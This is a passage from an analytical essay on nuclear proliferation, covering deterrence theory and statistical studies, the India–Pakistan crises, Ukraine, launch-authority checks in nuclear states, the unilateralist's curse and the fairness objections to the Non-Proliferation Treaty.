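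The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks Sagan concedes too much. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of Sagan's debate with Waltz for The National Interest, he points out that if bad management were the only problem, a world full of well-run arsenals would be very peaceful. He objects to the idea that wars start with an attacker whom deterrence has to stop. In 1939 Hitler hoped Britain would back down over Poland, Britain hoped Hitler would, and they went to war because neither did. Nuclear weapons would have given each side a reason to back down, but also a reason to expect the other to, so if both believed Waltz's theory, both might stand firm.

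The economist Thomas Schelling called such confrontations contests in risk-taking, because the side more willing to risk disaster tends to win. Trachtenberg fears that this rewards recklessness. He notes that Soviet policy became tougher after the country's first nuclear test in 1949. In 1962 American leaders chose to confront Moscow over Cuba although they thought this could lead to general war. He believes they would probably have invaded the island if there had been no settlement, even though they expected some of the missiles there to be ready to fire.

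He also doubts that we can learn much about two equally vulnerable powers from the early Cold War. Until about 1963, American leaders believed they could destroy the Soviet Union without suffering severe damage, and this put Moscow under pressure to yield. By the time the United States lost that advantage, the two sides had reached an understanding on their most dangerous political disputes.

This history is strong evidence against Waltz's later, stronger claim that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". It is weaker evidence against the claim that nuclear weapons make such wars rarer, because leaders who accept some risk of catastrophe may still be much more careful than the leaders of 1914.

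### The formal models

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker put the optimistic case in mathematical form in 1982. They argued that a bilateral conflict is most likely to become nuclear when only one side has the bomb, because that side need not fear nuclear retaliation. *More Will Be Worse* quotes their conclusion that the chance of a bilateral conflict becoming nuclear "decreases to zero when all nations are nuclear armed". They favoured selective proliferation, meaning the spread of the bomb to non-nuclear states that face a nuclear-armed enemy, rather than to every state.

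The selection matters because a new holder balances one nuclear-armed enemy but also gains an advantage over every neighbour without a bomb. If n of 200 countries have the bomb, there are n × (200 − n) pairs in which only one side has it. That is 1,719 pairs with nine holders and 3,600 with twenty. The number rises until half the countries have the bomb, and then falls.

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito (1981) distinguished deliberate nuclear war from accidental nuclear war. In their analysis, another nuclear state can make deliberate war less likely because an attacker must fear retaliation from one more state, but it also adds an arsenal from which a war could start by accident. The total risk can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Someone can therefore accept both Waltz's account of deterrence and Sagan's account of accidents without knowing whether another nuclear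 state would make war more likely.

The risk of deliberate war also depends on the number of pairs of holders, since a war needs at least two sides. With n holders there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine holders and 190 for twenty. Slightly more than doubling the number of holders therefore increases the number of pairs more than fivefold. If every pair were equally dangerous, the risk per pair would have to fall by about 80 percent to keep the total risk the same.

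Most pairs of nuclear-armed states have little to fight about. A nuclear-armed Brazil would form nine new pairs, none with a bitter enemy, while a nuclear-armed Iran would immediately face Israel and the United States. Waltz worried little about such rivalries because he thought the two superpowers would rather withdraw from a regional nuclear crisis than let it become a global one. *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimbala, 2017) warns that a world with several regional nuclear rivalries may be much harder to manage.

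Other models deal with smaller wars. In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox: if both sides are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a conventional one. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) presents a model in which a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. The conditions that make a nuclear war possible also create the fear of escalation that prevents small wars.

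Robert Powell's 2015 model, developed with Pakistan and India in mind, adds the balance of conventional forces. A challenger decides how much force to use, knowing that more force improves its chances in a limited war but also raises the risk of a nuclear one. The model predicts that a weak but determined state will become bolder once it has the bomb, because its stronger enemy can no longer safely use its full strength.

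### What the statistics can and cannot show

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus tested these ideas on yearly records of conflict between every pair of states. He found that war was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. Pairs of nuclear states also took more risks in minor disputes, as Snyder's paradox predicts.

His figures implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran the analysis and traced this effect to a computational error (Bell and Miller 2013). Their full study, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), used methods better suited to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and neither more nor less likely to have minor clashes. However, a study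 could easily miss a moderate effect because wars and pairs of nuclear states are both so rare.

They did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one side had the bomb. They think nuclear states widen their ambitions and start quarrels with countries they had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) disputes this after reanalysing their data with other ways of handling the differences between pairs of states. It finds that the emboldening effect is not robust, but that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed one.

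These studies keep disagreeing largely because of a selection problem. States do not acquire nuclear weapons at random, so nuclear pairs differ from other pairs in ways unrelated to the bomb. They can look peaceful because many nuclear states are far apart, some are allies, and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway. They can also look violent because a government with a dangerous enemy has more reason to build a bomb. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) gives the raw averages for 1954 to 2010, on a scale where zero means no military dispute.

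| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Years of data, all pairs combined | Average level of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has them | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have them | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs of countries average twenty-five times as much conflict as non-nuclear pairs, but this doesn't show that the bomb causes the difference. Most non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which would have no reason to fight with or without nuclear weapons. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict. A few bitter rivalries account for most of the nuclear average, and India and Pakistan are far ahead of the rest.

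Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much pairs of nuclear-armed rivals would have fought without the bomb. For each nuclear pair, they chose 17 to 27 other pairs with a similar history of conflict and calculated the weighted average that best matched the nuclear pair before both sides had the bomb. The later record of that average shows roughly what might have happened if they had not both acquired it. They could do this for only three rivalries. India and Pakistan fought more than the estimate after 1990, when Bailo and Goldsmith count Pakistan as nuclear-armed. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States. The result for India and Pakistan is uncertain, because the insurgency in Kashmir grew in the same years and could have raised the level of conflict by itself.

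Using records of military disputes, Michael Horowitz (2009) found that new nuclear states and their opponents were more prone to confrontation, and that this tendency faded as those states gained experience with the weapons. The result gives some support to Waltz's preference for slow spread, since rapid spread would create more inexperienced nuclear states at once. It also supports Sagan's view that newcomers are more dangerous, at least for a while.

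Deterrence may also push fighting into proxy conflicts, which most studies do not count. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found significantly more of it between nuclear states. If nuclear states fight through proxies instead of directly, the older data would overstate the peace because they leave out the harm to people living where the proxies fight.

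### Kargil and May 2025

In 1998 the political scientist Devin Hagerty called it an ironclad law that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. The next spring, Indian intelligence discovered Pakistani soldiers in mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India attacked the posts for almost two months with troops and aircraft. More than 1,000 Indian and Pakistani soldiers died, enough to meet the usual academic definition of a war.

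Sagan argues that Pakistani officers planned the 1999 Kargil operation because they believed nuclear weapons protected them from a large Indian response. They were partly right, since Indian forces never crossed the Line of Control. But India was preparing a wider offensive, and Pakistan's foreign secretary threatened to use "any weapon" in its arsenal. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, who said he was trying to avoid nuclear war, flew to Washington and then agreed to withdraw. Pakistan's military rulers later claimed that he had lost his nerve for no reason, while the Indian government concluded that its threats had worked. Each side therefore had grounds to expect the other to back down next time.

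*Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) argues that the same war supports Waltz, because nuclear deterrence best explains why it stayed small. India's reasons for restraint remain unclear. Its army chief said the government wanted international support, while some scholars believe the government feared Pakistan's bomb. Kargil refutes Hagerty's law, but it does not clearly refute Waltz, who had said that nuclear threats would not cover disputed land. That exception is large, though, because many hostile neighbours fight over disputed land.

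India has since become more willing to use force. After militant attacks, it sent soldiers across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016 and bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over four days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery, and India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

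Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998, but also describes India escalating further with each crisis between 2016 and 2025. A state that tries this has to do enough damage to gain something without provoking its enemy into using nuclear weapons. *Threading the Needle* (2025) concludes that opportunities to do this should be rare, but India has acted on three in nine years.

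India and Pakistan fought three wars before they had nuclear weapons, and the one in 1971 split Pakistan in two. They have fought nothing on that scale since. This fits Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons limit wars, but not his expectation that small nuclear states would want to avoid fighting altogether. More worryingly, each government may learn from every crisis it survives that it can go a little further in the next one.

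### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government agreed to give them up, and in December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

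The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that Ukraine should have a nuclear deterrent, and many people now think he was right. Russia's war in Ukraine fits Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's argument well. Russia, a nuclear-armed state, attacked a neighbour that had no bomb, and fear of its arsenal helped keep Western troops out of the war.

But Ukraine never had a working deterrent to surrender. The warheads were on its soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not decide to use them. To build a working deterrent, it would have had to take control of the weapons, redirect missiles built to hit America, and learn to maintain them, while its economy was collapsing and both Moscow and Washington wanted the weapons gone. Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before the work was finished. If Ukraine had survived those years with its own arsenal, it might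 well have deterred the invasion of 2022. But it is much harder to say whether it would have survived them, and a fair assessment of Mearsheimer's advice has to include that risk.

### A break-even calculation

If nuclear weapons prevent some wars but might cause a much worse one, the two effects can be compared in lives. Suppose that a new holder adds a 0.1 percent annual chance of nuclear use and removes a 1 percent annual chance of a conventional war. Both numbers are invented. If the nuclear event would kill N people and the conventional war C people, the new holder costs 0.001 × N lives a year on average and saves 0.01 × C. It saves lives overall only if

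N < 10 × C

The nuclear event would thus have to kill fewer than ten times as many people as the conventional war. For a war as small as Kargil, which killed about 1,000 people, the limit would be 10,000 deaths, and the Hiroshima bomb killed several times that number. For one as large as the Second World War, which killed more than 60 million, the limit would be over 600 million. The case for spread is therefore stronger if nuclear weapons prevent great wars than if they only prevent border fighting.

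N also has to be an average over every possible outcome of nuclear use, including the worst. Suppose that 99 out of 100 uses would kill 100,000 people each, and that the other would grow into a war that killed 500 million. The average would be about 5.1 million, nearly all of it from the one unlikely case. Waltz expected the damage to stay local, because the great powers would keep out and a few explosions would make everyone involved more cautious. Eisenhower expected a war in Europe to escalate. Trachtenberg quotes him as saying in private that once an exchange began, the United States "could not stop" until it had finished off the enemy.

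The 1 percent is just as uncertain, because statistical studies have not reliably measured the effect it represents. If the new holder's bomb lowered the chance of conventional war by only 0.1 percentage points, the nuclear event would have to be less deadly than the conventional war for the bomb to save lives on balance. If the bomb encouraged more small wars, as it may have done in Kashmir, the deaths in those wars would have to be subtracted from the lives it saved.

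The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That standard is too strict for Waltz, since one nuclear attack would not prove him wrong if the spread of the weapons had prevented enough large wars. But eighty years without a nuclear attack do not prove him right, nor do they prove that the arsenals are safe from accidents.

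## Checks and balances: who can stop a holder from using the weapon

The third premise is that wider access leaves fewer effective checks on each decision to use the weapon. Internal checks usually work before anything has happened, while most external checks work by making the holder fear the consequences. The same institution can be either kind, depending on who has the weapon. A parliament, for example, is an internal check on a government but an external one on a private company.

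### Locks, keys and second officers

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares the rules for launching nuclear weapons in all nine nuclear-armed states. It distinguishes the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. For example, a president may have the authority to order a launch but needs a submarine crew to fire the missiles. Most internal checks exist to keep the crew from launching without the president's order.

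The best-known check is the two-person rule, which takes several forms. Two people may have to act at the same moment, or each enter part of a code. One official may give an order while another checks that it is genuine. A state may also run separate chains of command for missiles and warheads, so that a launch needs orders from both. In France, a unit of the gendarmerie verifies the president's order through a chain separate from the one that carries it out. In the United States, four officers in two underground capsules normally turn keys together to launch a land-based missile. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must each enter a combination to open the safe that holds the firing key.

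A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The crew receives the code only with the launch order, so thieves or mutineers could not easily set off the weapon. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* reports that the United States has used these locks since the 1960s, but that its submarines had no comparable device until about 1997. British submarines still have none. The British defence ministry argues that a lock would add nothing because so many people must act together to fire a missile.

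Governments have also kept the bombs away from the armed forces. The US Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took custody of the country's nuclear weapons in 1947 and handed them to the military only gradually. India long left its warheads with civilian scientists, though a 2017 military doctrine puts them under the armed forces' Strategic Forces Command.

All these measures help prevent unauthorised people from using the weapon. They do much less to stop an authorised leader from giving a terrible order, because a valid code opens the lock whether or not the leader who sent it is sane. Somebody has to refuse such an order to stop it. The measures therefore reduce accidental use, which includes unauthorised launches, far more than unreasonable use.

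### Submarine B-59

The most famous refusal came during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were running low, so it had to surface that night. The National Security Archive (2022) has pieced together what probably happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and was met by searchlights, warning fire and aircraft passing 20 or 30 metres overhead. He thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But he could not get down quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the tower and could see that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky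 back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Popular accounts make this sound more like a formal veto. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* says that the captain and the political officer could normally have approved a launch between them, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. It adds that accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) printed the version given by Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit. In it, Savitsky shouts that they will blast the Americans, then calms down, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, from 1997, he avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo and did not mention his own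 part.

If the Archive's reconstruction is right, a blocked stairway and a colleague with a better view did more than any rule to keep Captain Savitsky from firing. Arkhipov helped because he had enough standing to contradict the captain and had seen the evidence himself. An officer below deck, with only Savitsky's word that war had started, might well have agreed to fire.

Armed forces do not generally encourage this sort of independence. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to command American missile crews, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. Lewis and Tertrais do cite an American submarine captain who said that in peacetime he would want confirmation and a justification before launching. But a government that wants its threats believed has good reason to choose officers who will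 obey.

### Presidents and committees

The American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. In November 1973 Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up the telephone in his office and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither legislators nor generals can overrule such an order. Officers at the Pentagon confirm the president's identity by checking codes from a card he carries. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not of the chain of command.

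Officers are required to obey only legal orders, and the laws of war require an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal. There may be little time to consult or refuse, since some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack.

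The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a way to restrain the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki, they planned to use a third bomb on 19 August 1945. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how President Truman learned of the plan and told them not to use another bomb without his explicit approval. The National Security Council put the principle in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The rule prevents a general from starting a nuclear war, but it also leaves nobody with the power to stop a president who wants to start one.

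Critics return to the president's power to order a nuclear attack whenever they distrust the person in office. During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Donald Trump shows many of the psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. Trump had told the United Nations the year before that the weapons could never be used. But the argument for reform does not depend on Trump's character, because every president has the same power. Most of the bills before Congress deal with first use, meaning a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not launched one. Both sides accept that there would be no time for a vote with missiles already in the air, but a president planning a first strike could often wait for one. However, some American allies want the threat of first use to remain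 credible, and they might want nuclear weapons of their own if they stopped believing in it.

Several other states involve more people in the decision to use nuclear weapons, at least on paper. The table follows Lewis and Tertrais except where China and Pakistan have since changed their arrangements.

| State | Who can order use | Who else may have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody |
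| Russia | President | Possibly the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Nobody, though two officials authenticate the order |
| France | President | Nobody, though a general reportedly enters a code to authenticate the order |
| China | Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs | Unclear; only one general still sits on it with Xi |
| Israel | Prime minister | At least one other person, probably the defence minister |
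| India | Prime minister, who chairs a council of ministers | In practice, perhaps the national security adviser |
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and officers under the prime minister | The committee, by consensus or majority vote |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Nobody, as far as outsiders know |

As the table shows, newer holders don't always have weaker internal checks than older ones. The formal rules in India and Pakistan call for more deliberation than those in the United States or France, and Lewis and Tertrais suggest that all nuclear-armed states might consider something similar. They find little evidence that adversaries take a threat less seriously because a committee has to approve carrying it out. But Nautilus Institute's *NC3 DECISION MAKING* concludes that in practice one leader holds the authority in nearly every nuclear-armed state.

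Pakistan shows how quickly a formal rule can lose its force. In November 2025 it amended its constitution to create a chief of defence forces, a post that the army chief, Asim Munir, also holds. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that he now ranks above the heads of the navy and air force and has full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. A law passed the same month lets the prime minister appoint the head of a new National Strategic Command, but only from among army generals and on the army chief's recommendation, according to The Gazette of Pakistan (2025). Officials told The Quint that the prime minister still chairs the only committee that can authorise use. Even if that is right, officers who owe their positions to Munir are unlikely to vote against him.

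China's commission had seven members in 2019. Xi has since removed most of them, and CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* reports that after the investigations of January 2026 only one general, Zhang Shengmin, remained on the commission with him. Zhang was still the only one in late October, when the party promoted him to its Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Even if the rules give Zhang a say, he may be afraid to oppose Xi after seeing what happened to his colleagues.

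### The American monopoly

Internal checks matter most when external ones are missing, as they largely were from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States was the only holder, so nobody could answer a nuclear attack with another. In August 1945 it dropped the only two nuclear weapons ever used in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This counts against the view that fewer holders always means less danger.

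But the two bombings are weaker evidence than they seem that a country is more likely to use the weapon when its enemy cannot retaliate. Both followed from a single directive of 25 July 1945, which told the air force to drop the first bomb and then others as they became ready. The United States was also in the last months of a world war and had already burned much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries. Few people then saw the atomic bomb as a different kind of weapon that required special restraint. Truman might have hesitated if Japan had been able to destroy San Francisco in return, but with only one episode, we cannot separate the effect of Japan's inability to retaliate from everything else that was unusual about 1945.

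Even a formal external check failed to prevent the bomb's use. A wartime agreement required the United States to get British consent before using the bomb against a third country, and Britain gave it in early July. Britain was fighting the same enemy and shared the American hope of ending the war, so it was never likely to object.

The monopoly then lasted four more years without another nuclear attack, despite the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949. In July 1948 Truman refused a request from the defence secretary, James Forrestal, to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. This restraint had several causes, including the small American stockpile, which was only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army's ability to overrun much of western Europe. The United States later fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam without using the bomb, although neither North Korea nor North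 Vietnam could have retaliated in kind. Both had allies that had nuclear weapons or would soon have them, so there was still some external check.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a sole holder may use the weapon, even if it is a democracy with civilian leaders, but it does not show that a second holder would have prevented that use or that a sole holder would usually use the weapon.

### When any one of many can act alone

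Adding holders can bring in external checks, but it also gives more people the chance to make a mistake that affects everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take a step that would affect the whole group, and each decides independently whether to take it. The group will then take the step more often than it should.

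Suppose nine governments separately consider destroying a dangerous regime's laboratories with a nuclear weapon, and the attack would do more harm than good. Eight judge this correctly and hold back, but the ninth is too optimistic and attacks. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, so the other eight governments' restraint makes no difference. This can happen even if no government is malicious or unusually foolish, and the more governments there are, the more extreme the highest estimate is likely to be. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at an auction, where the person who values an item most highly wins it and often pays too much.

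Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history does not clearly support this principle, and objects that people who acted without permission have mostly done good. Whistle-blowers and dissident scientists are natural examples. But when a whistle-blower is wrong, others can usually answer the claim and repair the damage, which is not true of a nuclear strike. The curse also applies to acting, not to refusing. When using the weapon is the dangerous step, giving more people the power to block it makes a mistaken attack less likely.

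The effect of such blocking can be put in numbers. Suppose that each holder faces one occasion on which the right answer is no, and that k people must all approve before the weapon can be used. Each wrongly says yes with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are wrong together is r multiplied by itself k times, or r^k. With n holders, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

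1 − (1 − r^k)^n

The table uses an invented error rate of 10 percent.

| Holders | Approvers in each | Chance of at least one wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 61% |
| 9 | 3, all independent | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 3, all independent | 63% |
| 9 | 3, but two usually follow the leader | 53% |

At this error rate, adding one independent approver per holder offsets a tenfold increase in the number of holders. Adding two cuts the risk for nine holders from 61 percent to below 1 percent, but with a thousand holders the risk returns to roughly its original level. The danger of wider access therefore depends on how many people within each holder must approve the weapon's use, as well as on how many holders there are.

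The last row drops the assumption of independence. Each of the leader's two subordinates now approves a wrong order nine times out of ten once the leader has approved it. The chance that one holder errs is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 percent, instead of 0.1 percent, so almost all the benefit of having three approvers disappears. Hierarchy has this effect because it rewards people for agreeing with their superiors. Bad information can have the same effect without any pressure, if everyone relies on the same false radar report. This is why the purges in China matter more than the number of seats on its commission, and why it mattered that Arkhipov was on the tower.

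Adding approvers also makes a justified order more likely to fail, which is the always/never dilemma again. If three people must all approve an order, and each independently refuses a justified one 10 percent of the time, it fails about 27 percent of the time. An enemy who knew this might doubt that retaliation would come. Delay and doubt matter much less for a first strike, so a state could sensibly require several approvals to start a nuclear war and fewer to answer an attack.

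### From states to armed groups to individuals

Deterrence between states depends on each having territory, cities and a population that an enemy can threaten. A state also needs thousands of people to build and maintain a nuclear arsenal, and some of them may refuse an order, leak a plan or insist on following procedure. Inspectors can visit its nuclear plants, and other governments can impose sanctions.

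An armed group faces some of these checks. Police can recruit informers among its members. If it governs territory or depends on a friendly state, it has something to lose, and a state that supplied its bomb would fear being identified. But a group that lives in hiding offers no obvious target for retaliation, and it can choose members for their devotion. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a clear chain of command when its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Five men released sarin, a nerve agent, on crowded trains and killed more than a dozen people. Involving several people did not prevent the attack, because they all deferred to Asahara. One of them, a heart surgeon, later described how he had hesitated before going ahead.

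An individual holder faces no internal checks, because there is no colleague to refuse and no second key. The threat of punishment still deters most people, but not someone who expects to die in the attack. Courts act only after the harm is done. In *Gun Control* (2000), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette places private weapons on a scale with nuclear weapons at the far end. Hardly anyone who defends a right to own guns thinks it extends to nuclear weapons, however responsible most owners might be, because one misuse would do so much harm. People disagree about where on the scale bans should begin. For guns that remain legal, LaFollette favours making owners pay for any harm their guns cause, even if they were not at fault. This gives gun owners a reason to be careful, but no private person could pay for the destruction of a city.

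This level of access is different simply because so many people would have it. If a million people could each set off a nuclear explosion, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion that year would be 63 percent. No plausible improvement in the average person's judgement would make such a world safe.

In a 2019 thought experiment called "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear weapon had needed only a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current, rather than enriched uranium or plutonium. Anyone could have built one at home, and sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city. Governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and batteries. In reality, fissile material is difficult to obtain, which has kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with governments and preserved most of the checks described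 above. That difficulty is an accident of physics, and another technology might have no such bottleneck.

### The price of policing everyone

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments became much better at preventing attacks. He thinks that if anyone could make a devastating weapon, governments might need to watch everybody nearly all the time. He describes a device with cameras and microphones that each citizen would wear so that officials could intervene before an attack. He presents this as a possible remedy for an extreme case, warns that it would have serious dangers of its own, and does not recommend it for the world as it is.

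The objection is that such a surveillance system would restore one check but remove others. A government that could stop any citizen from wiring up a bomb could also detect an opposition party planning its campaign, a journalist meeting a source or an officer deciding to disobey. Each of these people can restrain a government, and the system would make them easy to find and punish. The surveillance would be a dangerous capability with very few holders, who would face little resistance if they misused it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) accepts that such a vulnerable world is conceivable but doubts that technology is heading there, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance as the cure.

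The strength of this objection depends on how easy the weapon is to make. Nuclear safeguards cover a limited number of reactors, enrichment plants and shipments, and they barely affect private life, because the material is the hardest part of the weapon to obtain. If every kitchen contained the necessary ingredients, inspectors would have to search every home.

### Too few holders and too many

The third premise holds as access moves from governments to small groups and then to individuals, because fewer people take part in each decision and there is less to retaliate against. It does not hold when access spreads from one government to two. A single holder faces no rival that can answer in kind, so restraint depends on its own judgement and institutions. A second holder adds an external check, although it also adds another government that can make a mistake.

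Between those extremes, the checks on any one holder depend little on how many holders there are. A tenth nuclear-armed state would already face nine others that could retaliate, so adding an eleventh would hardly restrain it further. A new nuclear-armed state's internal checks might be better than America's or worse than North Korea's. The usual argument against such a state is stronger when it rests on the extra chances for error and on what is known about that government than when it claims that each newcomer weakens the checks on everyone.

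## The objection that non-proliferation protects the existing nuclear powers

The case against new nuclear-armed states also applies to existing ones, so critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suspect that it exists to protect the five states it allows to keep nuclear weapons. Their complaint usually conflates three claims: that the nuclear powers oppose proliferation to keep an advantage, that the policy preserves that advantage, and that the resulting inequality is unjustified.

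### Motive, effect and justification

The claim that governments intended non-proliferation to protect the existing nuclear powers needs evidence of what those governments wanted, such as internal documents or behaviour that a concern for safety alone would not explain. The claim that it does protect them needs a comparison with a world in which more states had the bomb, to see whether strong states would have less freedom. Neither kind of evidence settles whether the inequality is unjustified. That depends on whether the states without the bomb are better off under the rule than under any realistic alternative, whether they agreed to it freely, and whether the states that gain most give something in return.

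Pharmacists may support strict licensing because it keeps out competitors, and it may well raise their incomes, but it can still protect patients from dangerous mistakes. Their motive is a good reason to check their arguments, since they would probably make the same ones if licensing did no good, but it doesn't make the arguments false. Similarly, a government might sincerely want to prevent nuclear war and still put most of the burden on other countries, so good intentions don't show that a policy is fair.

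### The Soviet case against the Baruch Plan

The objection is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work and could inspect any country. Under the Baruch Plan, states that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

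Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the weapon and destroy all existing bombs within three months, then settle the details of enforcement later. Soviet officials objected that under Baruch's timetable they would have to open their country to inspectors and hand their nuclear industry to an authority with a pro-American majority while the United States still had its bombs. Without the veto they would have no protection against that majority. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan was meant to secure an American monopoly.

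The Soviet objection to the timetable was reasonable, but Gromyko's version was unfair in the other direction, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to find out whether Stalin was building his own. Stalin was in fact building one. Asterisk quotes Gromyko as later admitting he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the bomb either. The Soviet government was therefore serving its own interests when it called the American plan selfish, but the criticism may still have been correct.

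### Singh and "nuclear apartheid"

India raised this objection for decades, and in May 1998 it carried out five nuclear tests. Singh (1998) defended the tests a few months later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He was the prime minister's senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs, so the article is a government's defence of its own nuclear weapons.

He writes that India had called for an end to testing in 1954, a non-discriminatory treaty against proliferation in 1965 and a phased programme to eliminate nuclear weapons in 1988, but the nuclear powers rejected most of its proposals. After China attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, India sought a security guarantee abroad but did not get one. He points out that most countries that had given up the bomb were protected by another country's, and by his count only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. In his view, the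 indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 made the nuclear powers' temporary privilege permanent. He asks why deterrence would work in the West but not in India. He would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

This is a serious problem for a government that describes its own arsenal as a source of peace and India's as a source of danger, but much less of one for someone who considers all the arsenals dangerous. Singh also relies on the reasoning he attacks. He condemns China for helping Pakistan's nuclear programme because this made India less safe, but under his principle of equal security Pakistan had as good a claim to the bomb as India. The regional magazine Himal Southasian also disputed his facts, arguing that India was more secure before the tests than it had been ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and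 Sri Lanka had improved.

### Gusterson and the question of trust

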